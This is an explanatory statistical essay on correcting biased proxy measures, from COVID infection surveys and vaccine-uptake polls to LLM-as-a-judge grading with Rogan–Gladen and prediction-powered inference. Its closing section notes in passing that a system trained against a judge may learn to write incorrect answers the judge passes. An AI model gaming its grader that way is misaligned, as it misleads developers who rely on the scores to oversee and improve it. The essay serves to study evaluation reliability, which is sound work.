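The random surveys are also imperfect. They measure how many people would test positive on a given day, while the case count adds up new infections. Eales and colleagues convert one into the other by assuming that a swab detects 79% of infected people and that people test positive for 14 days on average. If the average in early 2021 were 10 days, the same survey result would imply 40% more infections, and the recorded share would be 41% instead of 57.6%. Colman and colleagues used a different conversion and estimated that the share was between 20% and 40% for most of the pandemic. Their estimates rose by 7.5 percentage points on average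 when they assumed a more sensitive swab test. Both surveys show that the share changed a great deal, but its level at any date is less certain than the narrow sampling intervals suggest.

The Dutch study applied the English share of 38.7% to cases in the Netherlands from late September to the end of 2020. This required assuming that testing policy, the supply of tests and people's willingness to take them were similar in both countries, and that the share did not vary with age. Colman and colleagues' results contradict the assumption about age, at least for England. Even within England, using the REACT-1 figure for that autumn instead of the ONS figure would have raised the estimated number of infections by about 29%.

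### Why a larger sample did not help

Far more people took ordinary tests than joined the random surveys, but a larger sample does not correct for bias. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues measured how informative a large biased sample is. They compared three American surveys that asked adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine with official vaccination records.

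| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | 4 points |

The smallest survey, Axios–Ipsos, was the most accurate, with 95% intervals that contained the benchmark in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and missed the benchmark. Axios–Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a random sample of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none. The Facebook survey recruited from the site's active users and did not adjust for education or race. Adjusting for these would have helped, but probably not enough, since the Household Pulse adjusted for both and its estimates were still more than ten points too high.

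Bradley and colleagues split the error of an unweighted survey into three factors. With M people in the population and n responses,

$$\text{error} = r \times \sqrt{\frac{M-n}{n}} \times \sigma.$$

Here r is the correlation, across the whole population, between responding and being vaccinated. The last factor, σ, is the standard deviation of vaccination status, which is 0.5 when half the population has had a dose. For 250,000 responses from 250 million adults, the square root is about 32, so a correlation of only 0.01 produces an error of 16 percentage points. That correlation is plausible. It arises if vaccinated adults are about twice as likely to respond as unvaccinated ones, in which case a true uptake of 50% appears as 67%. Doubling the number of responses would not change the error if vaccinated adults remained twice as likely to respond.

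A simple random sample of m people has a typical error of σ/√m, which equals 17 points when m is about 9. By this measure, a quarter of a million answers estimated national uptake about as accurately as nine people picked at random would have. Bradley and colleagues put the equivalent sample size below 10 for April 2021. The result depends on the benchmark, but if the official count was 5% too low, the error would still be 14 points and the equivalent sample 13 people.

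The Facebook survey's organisers had advised caution with its estimates of absolute levels and intended it for comparisons over time and between places. Comparisons over time were also unreliable, because the error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, making vaccination appear to rise faster than it did. The survey's ranking of the states agreed poorly with the official one in March, although the agreement was much better by May.

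### Correcting local tests with a regional survey

A large biased sample becomes useful once its bias has been measured against a random sample. England's random surveys estimated infections well for the country or a region, but had few swabs from any one local authority. *Improving local prevalence estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infections using a causal debiasing framework* (Nicholson, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021) compares local data from REACT, one of the random surveys, with data from the ordinary testing programme. REACT had between 248 and 2,387 swabs per local authority in a survey round, while the ordinary programme had between 1,117 and 42,458 tests. The paper's method measures the bias of ordinary testing in each of England's nine regions and uses the result to correct the local figures.

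They describe the bias with a single number, δ, which compares the odds that an infected person takes a test with the odds for someone who is not infected:

$$\delta = \log \frac{\text{odds of being tested if infected}}{\text{odds of being tested if not infected}}.$$

When δ is 3, the odds are about 20 times higher for infected people. For each week with survey data, REACT provides the number of infected people in a region, and the testing programme provides the numbers of positive and negative tests. These numbers determine δ. Nicholson and colleagues assume that δ changes smoothly from week to week, which lets them estimate it between survey rounds. They then apply each region's δ to the test counts of its local authorities.

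For example, a hypothetical town of 100,000 people might record 2,000 tests in a week, 200 of them positive. Nearly everyone is uninfected, so the 1,800 negative tests mean that about 1.8% of uninfected residents took a test. With δ at 3, an infected resident's chance of being tested is about 27%. The 200 positives therefore represent 200/0.27, or about 740, infected people, which is 0.74% of the town. The share of positive tests, 10%, would overstate this more than thirteenfold, while the recorded cases, 0.2% of the town, would understate it nearly fourfold.

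Using δ works better than multiplying cases by a fixed factor when the amount of testing changes. If the town doubles its testing and δ stays at 3, the share of infections recorded rises from 27% to 43%, and the same 740 infected people produce about 320 positive tests. Multiplying by the fixed factor would then give nearly 1,200 infections. Nicholson's method still gives 740, because it uses the negative tests to adjust for the extra testing. But the method depends on δ being right for the town. If the town's true δ were 2.5 and its region's were 3, there would be about 1,100 infected people in the original example, and using the region's value would give only two thirds of that number.

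To validate the method, Nicholson and colleagues compared corrected local estimates with REACT's local results in five survey rounds. The average error was −0.08 percentage points in November 2020, −0.07 in January 2021 and 0.01 in February, and it was no larger than 0.03 in the next two rounds. If 1% of people are infected, an error of 0.08 points is 8% of the prevalence. The corrected estimates also had narrower intervals than REACT's local results.

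These averages are a weaker test than they seem, because the regional figures used to set δ came from the same survey rounds as the local figures used to check it, and included many of the same swabs. Local errors also cancel within each region, so the average was almost certain to be close to zero. Agreement for individual local authorities is better evidence, because the method could have got the regional total right and still assigned infections to the wrong local authorities. The local estimates have narrow intervals, but they share any error in the region's δ, so adding them up gives a regional total about as uncertain as the survey behind it.

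Nicholson and colleagues also ran two more demanding checks. In the first, they left out the January 2021 round and estimated δ from the other rounds. The intervals widened, as expected, but the average error for January was only 0.05 points, with a standard error of 0.03. In the second, they estimated a single δ for all of England instead of one per region. The local results remained accurate, so δ must have differed only modestly between regions that winter. The differences may have been greater before September 2020 and after March 2021, when the regional estimates diverged more, though their intervals were wide and often overlapped.

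### How long a correction factor lasts

Leaving out the January round still left surveys on both sides of the gap. A health department that has stopped surveying has only the last factor and must decide how far to trust it. The simplest model for this is a random walk in the logarithm of the correction factor, f = 1/q:

$$\log f_t = \log f_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \operatorname{var}(\varepsilon_t) = \tau^2.$$

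Nicholson and colleagues use a close relative that pulls δ back towards a long-run average, so that its uncertainty eventually levels off. In a random walk it never does. If the last survey measured log f with variance v₀, then each later period adds τ², and after k periods the variance is

$$v_k = v_0 + k\tau^2.$$

On a log scale, a standard deviation of 0.1 is an error of roughly 10%. With a survey error of 10% and a drift of 5% a month, the variance after a year is 0.01 + 12 × 0.0025 = 0.04, so the error is 20%. Most of the variance comes from drift, so even a perfect survey would have left an error of 17%.

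A new survey does not make the old factor worthless, and surveyors can combine the two in the same way as old and new duck factors. If the carried-forward factor has variance P on the log scale and the new survey has variance R, the new survey gets the weight

$$w = \frac{P}{P+R}$$

and the combination has variance PR/(P + R). After a year, P is 0.04 and R is 0.01, so the new survey gets 80% of the weight. If the old factor was 3 infections per case and the new survey finds 4, the combined factor is 3 × (4/3)^0.8, or about 3.8, with an error of 8.9%. The table shows where this settles when surveyors repeat a survey with a 10% error at fixed intervals and drift continues at 5% a month.

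| Time between surveys | Weight on each new survey | Error just after a survey | Error just before the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 39% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| 3 months | 57% | 7.5% | 11.5% |
| 6 months | 69% | 8.3% | 14.8% |
| 12 months | 79% | 8.9% | 19.5% |
| 24 months | 87% | 9.3% | 26.2% |

The last column sets the survey interval. Ignoring the help from older surveys, an error limit of s allows surveyors to wait

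$$k = \frac{s^2 - v_0}{\tau^2}$$

periods. A limit of 15% gives five months here. Doubling the drift cuts that to little more than one month, since the interval depends on the square of τ. Halving the survey error to 5% would stretch the five months only to eight, although it requires about four times as many people. If the cost of a survey is proportional to its size, the cheapest plan makes v₀ half of s², so that the survey and the drift each use half of the permitted variance. For a 15% limit, this means surveys with an error of about 10.6%, repeated every four and a half months. A high fixed cost per survey would favour larger and rarer ones.

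Past surveys also provide an estimate of τ. Across the three main REACT-1 periods, the log of the recorded share rose by 0.71 and then fell by 0.53, over about 16 months in total. Treating these changes as steps of a random walk gives a τ of about 0.22, or roughly 20% a month. Two changes are too few for a reliable estimate, and the conversion to new infections may account for part of them. But if the figure is approximately right, a factor with a 10% error would have been off by more than 20% after a month, and REACT-1's monthly rounds were not too frequent. The American model mentioned above holds its recorded share constant from January 2021 until home tests became widely available that autumn, although the English share was about twice its 2020 level for much of that time.

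The random walk is itself a simplification. Colman and colleagues fit the ONS survey very closely by giving each variant a constant share in each region and age group, and concluded that people's testing habits were stable for months at a time. This suggests that q jumped when a variant arrived or a policy changed, and moved little in between. A fixed survey schedule is then inefficient, because an extra survey straight after a change in testing rules would be more useful than one in a month without changes.

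As in bird surveys, a steady trend in the factor causes larger errors than random movement. Random steps of 5% a month add up to 17% after a year, but a rise of 5% every month compounds to 80%. The random-walk interval allows only for random steps, so the true value can fall far outside it when there is a trend. New surveys also help less than the table suggests in that case, because the old factor they are combined with is always wrong in the same direction.

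Extending the trend forward is risky when there have been few surveys. Suppose two surveys were done a year apart, each with a 10% error, and the factor drifts by 5% a month on top of any trend. Projecting the change between them another year ahead has an error of about 33%, because it doubles the second survey's error and adds the first's. Keeping the last factor unchanged has an error of 20% plus whatever the trend contributes. Projection is better only if the true trend exceeds about 26% a year.

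### Using past errors when there is no new survey

Another approach is to look at how wrong the proxy was on earlier occasions and assume it will be about as wrong this time. *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts* (Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha, 2026) turns this into a method that needs only the published estimates and their standard errors, not the individual records. All three researchers work at Meta, where analysts often have to judge an experiment from an early measure because the outcome they care about takes a long time to appear.

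For each past occasion j on which both measurements exist, the method takes the gap dⱼ between the proxy estimate and the direct one. The average gap, b, estimates the proxy's usual bias. The spread of the gaps comes partly from sampling error, so the method subtracts the average sampling variance and keeps the remainder, γ², as the variance of the bias itself. It sets γ² to zero if the remainder is negative. A new proxy estimate x with standard error s then has the 95% interval

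$$x - b \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{s^2 + \gamma^2}.$$

The average gap shifts the interval, and the spread widens it. A larger proxy sample reduces s but not γ, so γ sets a minimum width for the interval.

Applying the method to the three main REACT-1 periods on a log scale gives an average recorded share of 38%, or 2.6 infections per case, with a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 4.8. Even this interval is too narrow, because the method treats an average and a spread calculated from only three periods as exact. The standard formula for predicting a fourth value from three would allow a factor of about six in either direction, a range that includes the impossible result of more cases than infections. When there are few past occasions, Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues instead resample them many times, recalculate b and γ each time, and build the interval from the results. They say this reduces the problem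 but cannot remove it.

The simulations estimated how common a yes-or-no outcome was in a new population when the relation between proxy and outcome varied between populations. Unadjusted intervals missed the true value too often. Intervals from a standard correction, which adds the average error found in earlier populations, did better with small samples but got worse as samples grew, because they shrank around an estimate that was still biased. The adjusted intervals stopped shrinking at a minimum width and came much closer to the intended coverage. With 5 populations, the simple version of these intervals sometimes had too little coverage when the bias was severe, and resampling improved it. With 25, the shortfall was smaller.

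They also tested the method on real data by hiding the direct measurement for one case at a time and predicting it from the others. In one test, a text classifier estimated the share of toxic comments at 25 online publications where people had labelled the comments. In the other, a model's early predictions were the proxy for the long-term effects of a set of controlled experiments.

| Test | Proxy intervals that overlapped the direct interval, before and after adjustment | Average width relative to the direct interval, before and after |
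|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 64%, then 96% | 0.5, then 1.3 |
| Long-term experiments | 68%, then 100% | 1.2, then 2.9 |

Overlap is a lenient criterion, because two independent 95% intervals of equal width for the same quantity overlap more than 99% of the time. An overlap of 96% therefore does not establish that the adjusted intervals contain the truth 95% of the time, but an overlap of only 64% or 68% is clear evidence that the original intervals were far too narrow. The widths show how little information the proxies provided. An interval 2.9 times as wide as the direct measurement's is roughly what analysts would get by measuring directly with an eighth of the data, though it may still be useful if the direct result is months away.

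This method works only if the next bias comes from the same distribution as the past ones. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot correct for a drastic change in the relation between proxy and truth. A gradual trend in the bias is also a problem. In the Facebook survey, the error on vaccine uptake kept growing, so the average of earlier errors would have been too small a correction in May.

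The German vaccine surveys in *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* are a worse case. Seven of the eight surveys that started between February and June 2021 underestimated uptake among adults under 60, and their median error was 2.6 percentage points. Nearly all of the 26 later surveys overestimated it, and the median error over all 34 was 9.8 points. An analyst who had estimated the bias from the early surveys would have adjusted most of the later results upwards, away from the truth, with an uncertainty range too narrow to cover the error.

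### After the infection surveys

REACT-1 ended in March 2022, just as the relation between infections and recorded cases changed again. The ONS survey was still running that June, which let Colman and colleagues see that ordinary testing was recording a smaller share of infections once tests were no longer free. An official who had only the case counts and a winter estimate of infections per case would have mistaken part of that change for a decline in infections. The interval of 1.5 to 4.8 infections per case would not have been a safe guide either, because it was based on three periods of free testing.

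Eales and colleagues warned that, with less money for community surveys, health services would need other ways to track how infections relate to severe illness. Hospital admissions are an obvious substitute because they depend less on who decides to take a test, but their relation to infections also changed. Eales and colleagues estimate that 2.6% of infections led to hospital admission in 2020 and 0.76% between September 2021 and March 2022, as vaccination spread and Omicron, which causes milder illness, replaced Delta. One admission thus represented about 38 infections in the first period and 130 in the second. The number of infections per death rose from about 150 to 1,000. Applying the 2020 factor to admissions in the second period would have missed 70% of the infections.

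Sewage contains virus from everyone who sheds it, tested or not, so sewage measurements don't depend on who takes a test. Converting the amount of virus into a number of people still requires a factor, and the amount each person sheds can change with new variants and immunity. *Integrating wastewater and randomised prevalence survey data for national COVID surveillance*, a study covering England, took its local infection estimates from the method of Nicholson and colleagues, which depends on REACT. Without a random survey, sewage measurements can still show a sudden rise, but the factor for converting them to infections goes out of date, as the factor for cases does.

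## Grading AI answers with an AI judge

AI developers now rely on one language model, the *judge*, to mark thousands of another model's answers as correct or incorrect. Like a swab test for infection, the judge gives a yes-or-no result that is sometimes wrong. People grade a few hundred answers of the same kind. The target quantity, θ, is the share of all answers that people would call correct, and the proxy index, p, is the share that the judge passes. Judges also compare pairs of answers, in which case θ is a system's *win rate*, the share of comparisons that people would decide in its favour.

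Developers often report p as if it were θ. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose correcting p with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from screening test results.

### Correcting for two kinds of error

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of correct answers that it passes, and its *specificity* is the share of incorrect answers that it fails. The answers it passes are therefore a mix of correct ones and mistakes:

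$$p = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity}).$$

Collecting the terms in θ gives

$$p = 1 - \text{specificity} + \theta\,(\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1),$$

and solving for θ gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

Suppose a judge passes 70% of answers and has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The corrected share of correct answers is (0.7 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.4/0.6, or about 67%. If 667 of 1,000 answers are correct, the judge passes about 600 of them and about 100 of the 333 incorrect ones, for a total of 700, or 70%.

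This judge would pass 30% of the answers from a system that was always wrong and 90% of those from a system that was always right. Lee and colleagues show that, with these error rates, the raw share overstates a system's accuracy, θ, when θ is below 75% and understates it when θ is above 75%.

The denominator, called *Youden's J*, is the width of that range, here 0.6. Dividing by it stretches the range back to 0% to 100%, which also stretches any error in p. With a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5, J is only 0.1, so a chance difference of two points in the pass share moves the estimate by 20 points. When J is zero, the judge passes the same share of correct and incorrect answers, so its verdicts contain no information about θ.

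Errors in sensitivity and specificity matter too. With n judged answers, and with people having found m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect answers in the calibration sample, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{\text{spec}(1-\text{spec})}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{\text{sens}(1-\text{sens})}{m_1}\right].$$

Suppose the judge in the example grades 10,000 answers, and people grade another 300 and find 200 correct. The correction removes the judge's bias, but the corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 2.7 points for the 300 human grades alone. The corrected estimate is less precise because the formula uses the human grades only to estimate the judge's error rates, and not to estimate the share of correct answers directly.

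Lee and colleagues work out when the correction does better than human grades alone, assuming an unlimited number of judged answers. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the correction to do better. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models. None was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than most. On AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

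Their other Arena tests show that correction can make a ranking better or worse. They ranked six models by win rate in 100 random splits of the data, each time using a tenth of the comparisons for calibration. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw ranking never matched the one from human votes, but the corrected ranking did in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1, the raw ranking was right in 86% of splits and the corrected one in only 46%, because noise in the estimated error rates outweighed the bias that the correction removed. When they used 40% of the comparisons for calibration, GPT-4.1's corrected ranking was right in 75% of splits and its raw ranking in 61%.

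### Adding back the average gap

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not need the two error rates. Write Y for the human grade of an answer, 1 if correct and 0 if not, and Ŷ for the judge's. For any set of answers, the mean of Y equals the mean of Ŷ plus the mean of Y − Ŷ. The judge supplies the first of these on the large sample, and people supply the second on the calibration sample:

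$$\hat\theta = \bar{\hat Y}_{\text{large}} + \overline{(Y - \hat Y)}_{\text{cal}}.$$

This is the difference estimator from bird surveys, with the judge's verdicts in place of rapid counts. In the example, people call 200 of the 300 calibration answers correct. The judge passes 210, made up of 180 of those 200 and 30 of the other 100. Its pass rate is therefore 10/300, or 3.3 points, higher than people's, and subtracting 3.3 points from 70% again gives an estimate of 67%.

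The plain version gives the judge's verdicts full weight however poor they are. A tuned version, called PPI++, multiplies them by a weight λ:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_{\text{cal}} + \lambda\left(\bar{\hat Y}_{\text{large}} - \bar{\hat Y}_{\text{cal}}\right).$$

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain version, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. For a large judged sample, the best λ is close to the slope of a regression of human grades on the judge's verdicts. For yes-or-no grades, that slope is the share correct among answers the judge passed minus the share correct among those it failed. In the example, this is 180/210 − 20/90, or 0.63. The tuned version is therefore the regression estimator of double sampling.

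*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the methods mathematically. When the calibration answers are a random sample from the same population, the tuned version has the smallest variance possible in large samples, followed by the plain version and then Rogan–Gladen. The table applies the paper's formulas to 10,000 judged answers and 300 human grades, assuming a true share of two thirds and equal sensitivity and specificity. Using the human grades alone gives an error of 2.7 points.

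| Sensitivity and specificity | J | Error of Rogan–Gladen | Error of plain prediction-powered inference | Error of the tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.5 points | 1.4 points | 1.3 points |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.2 points | 1.9 points | 1.7 points |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 points | 2.6 points | 2.2 points |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 6.7 points | 3.1 points | 2.5 points |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 14.4 points | 3.6 points | 2.7 points |

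The tuned version never does worse than human grades alone in large samples, because it gives a poor judge's verdicts a weight near zero. The 85% threshold therefore applies only to Rogan–Gladen. But a mediocre judge still contributes little. In the table, ten thousand verdicts from a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 cut the error by less than a fifth.

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on three pairs of models, each including Claude Opus 4, with 414 to 494 Arena votes per pair. They used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and calibrated on a random tenth of the votes, repeating the split 1,000 times. In some cases, the intervals from the raw verdicts never contained the true win rate. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with the plain version and 27 to 30 with the tuned one.

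The tuned version was clearly the best of the three, but by the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would have given an interval about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges' J was between 0.14 and 0.46, too low to help, and estimating the weight from so few votes probably added some error. For these comparisons, using the human votes without the judge would have been as good.

### Reusing error rates on another system

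Human grading costs far less per system if a developer can measure a judge's error rates once, on one AI system's answers, and reuse them for every later system. The Rogan–Gladen estimator appears to allow this, but prediction-powered inference does not.

Suppose the judge passes 50% of a second system's answers, with the same sensitivity and specificity as before. Rogan–Gladen correctly gives (0.5 − 0.3)/0.6, or 33%. Applying the first system's average gap gives 47%, and the tuned version with the first system's calibration sample gives 54%. Both are wrong because the average gap and the regression slope depend on the share of answers that are correct. Lee and colleagues also found that only Rogan–Gladen was unbiased in simulations where this share differed between the calibration and test samples while the error rates stayed fixed.

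This is the old choice between two regression lines. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that, with a calibration sample from system C, the Rogan–Gladen estimate for system A can be written as

$$\hat\theta_A = \bar Y_C + \frac{1}{J}\,(p_A - p_C).$$

Rogan–Gladen has the same form as the tuned version, but its weight is 1/J, or 1.67 in the example, instead of 0.63. It uses the inverse regression, while the tuned version uses the direct one. If the judge has the same error rates on two systems, their pass shares differ by J times the difference in θ. Any method that borrows calibration from another system therefore has to divide by J, which makes Rogan–Gladen less precise.

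That tradeoff is worthwhile only if the error rates are the same for both systems. Lee and colleagues assume that they are, reasoning that developers use the same judge and instructions throughout. Their simulations build in this assumption, and their Arena tests draw the calibration and test comparisons from the same collection, so neither shows whether it holds. There are good reasons to doubt it. Judges can respond to length and style, and a stronger system's mistakes may be harder to spot, which would lower the judge's specificity as systems improve.

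Fiedler tested the assumption on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges saw each model's reasoning without the letter of its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct choice. The answer key was the direct measurement, and a random third of the questions was the calibration sample. Fiedler measured the judges' error rates on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models, to imitate a developer who has grades only for an older system. The table shows the results for biology with Mistral Large as the judge. The estimates are medians over resampled data, so the differences do not match exactly.

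| Method | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 points |
| Raw pass share | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate calibration | 80.6% | 66.5% | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) |

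Gemma was the better model, but the correction with borrowed error rates put it 33 points behind Qwen. That estimate was further from the truth than the raw verdicts, and its interval firmly excluded zero. The judge had passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. With the second judge, Gemma 4 31B, the correction also put the better model behind, by 21.8 points.

Separate calibration with the tuned version got the direction right, but its interval also missed the true difference. That estimator is centred on the truth over many random splits, so the miss probably comes from which questions fell into this calibration sample. The miss is still a reason not to trust a narrow interval when J is as low as Gemma's, about 0.09.

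The bias from borrowing has a simple formula. If the judge's sensitivity on the new system A exceeds that on the calibrated system B by Δsens, and its specificity by Δspec, then the Rogan–Gladen estimate for A is off by

$$\frac{\theta_A\,\Delta\text{sens} - (1-\theta_A)\,\Delta\text{spec}}{J_B}.$$

For Gemma in biology, the two differences were −0.242 and −0.047, and J on Qwen's answers was 0.383. The formula gives a bias of about −46 points, which accounts for most of the 52-point error.

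Fiedler recommends that developers report J for each system and the difference between the two, and distrust shared calibration when the interval for that difference excludes zero. This check gave a clear warning for biology but not for mathematics, where the interval included zero. The models were almost tied in mathematics, with a true difference of +0.3 points, but with Mistral Large as the judge, the borrowed correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind (interval −15.6 to −3.0).

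A check based on J also can't detect the most damaging kind of difference. If a judge is more lenient with one system, passing 5 percentage points more of both its correct and its incorrect answers, sensitivity rises by as much as specificity falls, so J stays the same. The two terms in the formula then add up instead of cancelling, and the bias is 0.05/J, or 8 points in the running example.

Fiedler's engineering questions come close to this case. Mistral Large had higher sensitivity on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's (0.71 against 0.65) but lower specificity (0.64 against 0.80). The interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the borrowed correction put Gemma 20.8 points ahead when the true lead was 1.2. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately, or putting both into the bias formula, would be a better check than comparing J.

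Properly checking whether reuse is safe takes so many human grades that it removes most of the savings. For a single new system, the check takes more human grading than doing without reuse. Suppose people grade 300 answers from each of two systems in the running example. Those 600 grades estimate the bias from reuse only to within about 10 percentage points either way. The 300 grades for the new system alone would measure its share of correct answers to within about 5 points, without a judge.

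Reuse makes more sense for a developer with many similar systems. After measuring the bias on perhaps ten of them, the developer could treat the next system's bias as another draw from the same distribution and widen that system's interval accordingly, as Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues did with past errors in proxies. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, which helps if systems differ mainly in length. Chen and colleagues' results give some idea of how much J could vary. For GPT-5.2 it was 0.46 on one pair of models and 0.14 on the other two, but with fewer than 50 votes per pair, much of that difference could be chance.

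As Fiedler notes, a developer who switches to a new judge can run it on the answers that people have already graded and calculate its error rates without any new human work.

### Watching for drift with a few human grades

Even for a single system, a calibration can go out of date when the questions change or the provider updates the judge. A developer could have people grade a small random share of answers and keep testing whether the calibration still holds, but an ordinary statistical test repeated after every new grade will eventually give a false alarm.

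*Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) presents a test that remains valid no matter when the developer checks the results. An *e-value* is a running measure of evidence. It behaves like the total held by a gambler who starts with 1 and, if nothing is wrong, plays a game with fair or unfavorable odds. If nothing is wrong, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

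Suppose a developer tolerates 30% incorrect answers. The total is multiplied by 1.035 for each incorrect answer and by 0.985 for each correct one, so on average it stays level when exactly 30% are incorrect. Usually only the judge's verdict is available, and the developer uses the factor for that verdict. For a randomly chosen share π of answers, a person also grades the answer, and the factor becomes

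$$e(\text{judge}) + \frac{e(\text{human}) - e(\text{judge})}{\pi}.$$

Dividing by π scales up each human correction to account for the answers that nobody checked. If people grade 10% of answers, an incorrect answer that the judge passed multiplies the total by 0.985 + 0.05/0.1, or 1.485. A correct answer that it failed multiplies the total by 0.535. On average, the factor is the same as if people had graded every answer, whatever the judge's error rates are and even if they change. The test therefore needs no earlier calibration, but the answers that people grade must be chosen at random.

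If the share of incorrect answers rises to 40%, the total reaches 20 after about 1,100 answers with the judge from the running example, and people will have graded 110 of them. Without the judge, the best bet of this kind would need about 130 human grades, or 1,300 answers at the same rate of checking, so the judge shortens the wait by about a sixth. Csillag and colleagues report that their method worked with data costs often 100 to 1,000 times lower, in applications such as estimating diabetes from survey answers. Savings that large require predictions far better than this judge's.

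The factor must never be negative, so with these stakes people have to grade at least 5% of answers. A developer who can't have that many graded has to bet less on each answer and wait longer for an alarm.

### Several graders and no human grades

Some developers would prefer to compare several judges with one another instead of using human grades. If three judges each mark every answer as correct or incorrect, their verdicts can combine in eight ways, and the frequencies of these combinations give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the share of correct answers, three sensitivities and three specificities. If the judges make their mistakes independently and are better than chance, the frequencies determine all seven unknowns.

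Judges often misgrade the same answers. In a hypothetical case, half of the answers are correct, and each of three judges grades 80% of all answers correctly. All three misgrade the same 10% of answers, perhaps because the reasoning is persuasive but mistaken, and their other errors are independent. The judges then agree so often that the method estimates their accuracy at 90%, because it counts their shared mistakes as correct grades. Adding more judges with the same weakness would not reveal the problem.

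*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) weakens the independence assumption. Its method, developed for social scientists who use AI to label texts, allows the judges' errors to be correlated as long as observed features of the text explain the correlation. For example, if all judges do worse on long or complicated texts, their errors need to be independent only among texts of similar length and complexity. The features can include *embeddings*, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent a text.

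They advise using models from different families and varying the prompts, which should make shared errors less common. With more than three judges, there are more observed frequencies than unknowns, so a poor fit can reveal that the assumption is false. A good fit is weaker evidence that it is true, because models trained on similar data may share a misconception that no measured feature captures. Egami and Shin present their method as a complement to methods that use human labels, which need no assumption about the judges' errors. For a developer who can get even a few hundred human grades, a method that uses them is safer.

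### When a judge also selects or trains the system

Besides measuring answers, developers use judges to choose which answer to show a user or to train a system towards higher scores. These uses change the error rates.

Suppose the system in the running example writes two independent answers to each question and shows one that the judge passes, if there is one. The pass share rises from 70% to 91%, and the share of correct answers rises from 67% to 80%. But the Rogan–Gladen correction with the old error rates estimates the share of correct answers as (0.91 − 0.3)/0.6, or 102%. The old rates no longer apply because selection favours answers that the judge passes, including incorrect ones. Among the selected answers, the judge's sensitivity is 0.975 and its specificity is 0.35.

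The tuned version of prediction-powered inference, with its old calibration sample, correctly gives 66.7 + 0.635 × 21, or 80%. Selecting answers by verdict changes how many pass, but the share correct stays at 86% among passed answers and 22% among failed ones. The direct regression line still holds because it depends only on those two shares. The earlier case was the reverse, since the second system had a different share of correct answers but the same error rates, and only Rogan–Gladen worked. Neither correction is generally safe to reuse, and the choice between them depends on what has changed.

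Training can invalidate both. If a system learns to write incorrect answers that the judge passes, a smaller share of the passed answers will be correct, and calibration samples collected before that training will not contain such answers.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, try to forecast, before any training, how much people will gain when a developer optimises a judge's score. They model optimisation as giving more weight to high-scoring answers in a fixed pool. The strength of the optimisation, d, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new mix of answers departs from the old. For small d, the gain in average human rating is approximately

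$$A\sqrt{d} + B\,d.$$

The coefficient A is √2 times the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings, times the standard deviation of the ratings. B is the curvature, which depends on how people rate the answers with extreme scores. Two judges with the same correlation can therefore lead to different gains. With a correlation of 0.5 and a rating standard deviation of 1, the first term gives a gain of 0.22 at a d of 0.1. A curvature of −0.5 would lower this to 0.17.

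Choi and colleagues estimated both coefficients from 30% of the items in several collections with repeated human ratings, then predicted the gain on the other 70%. Using both A and B gave more accurate predictions than using A alone, including when GPT-4o was the judge. They tested only values of d up to 0.10. Showing the higher-scoring of two answers already gives a d of about 0.19 if scores are continuous, so even light selection can go beyond the tested range. Their formula also does not predict where gains turn into losses under strong optimisation.

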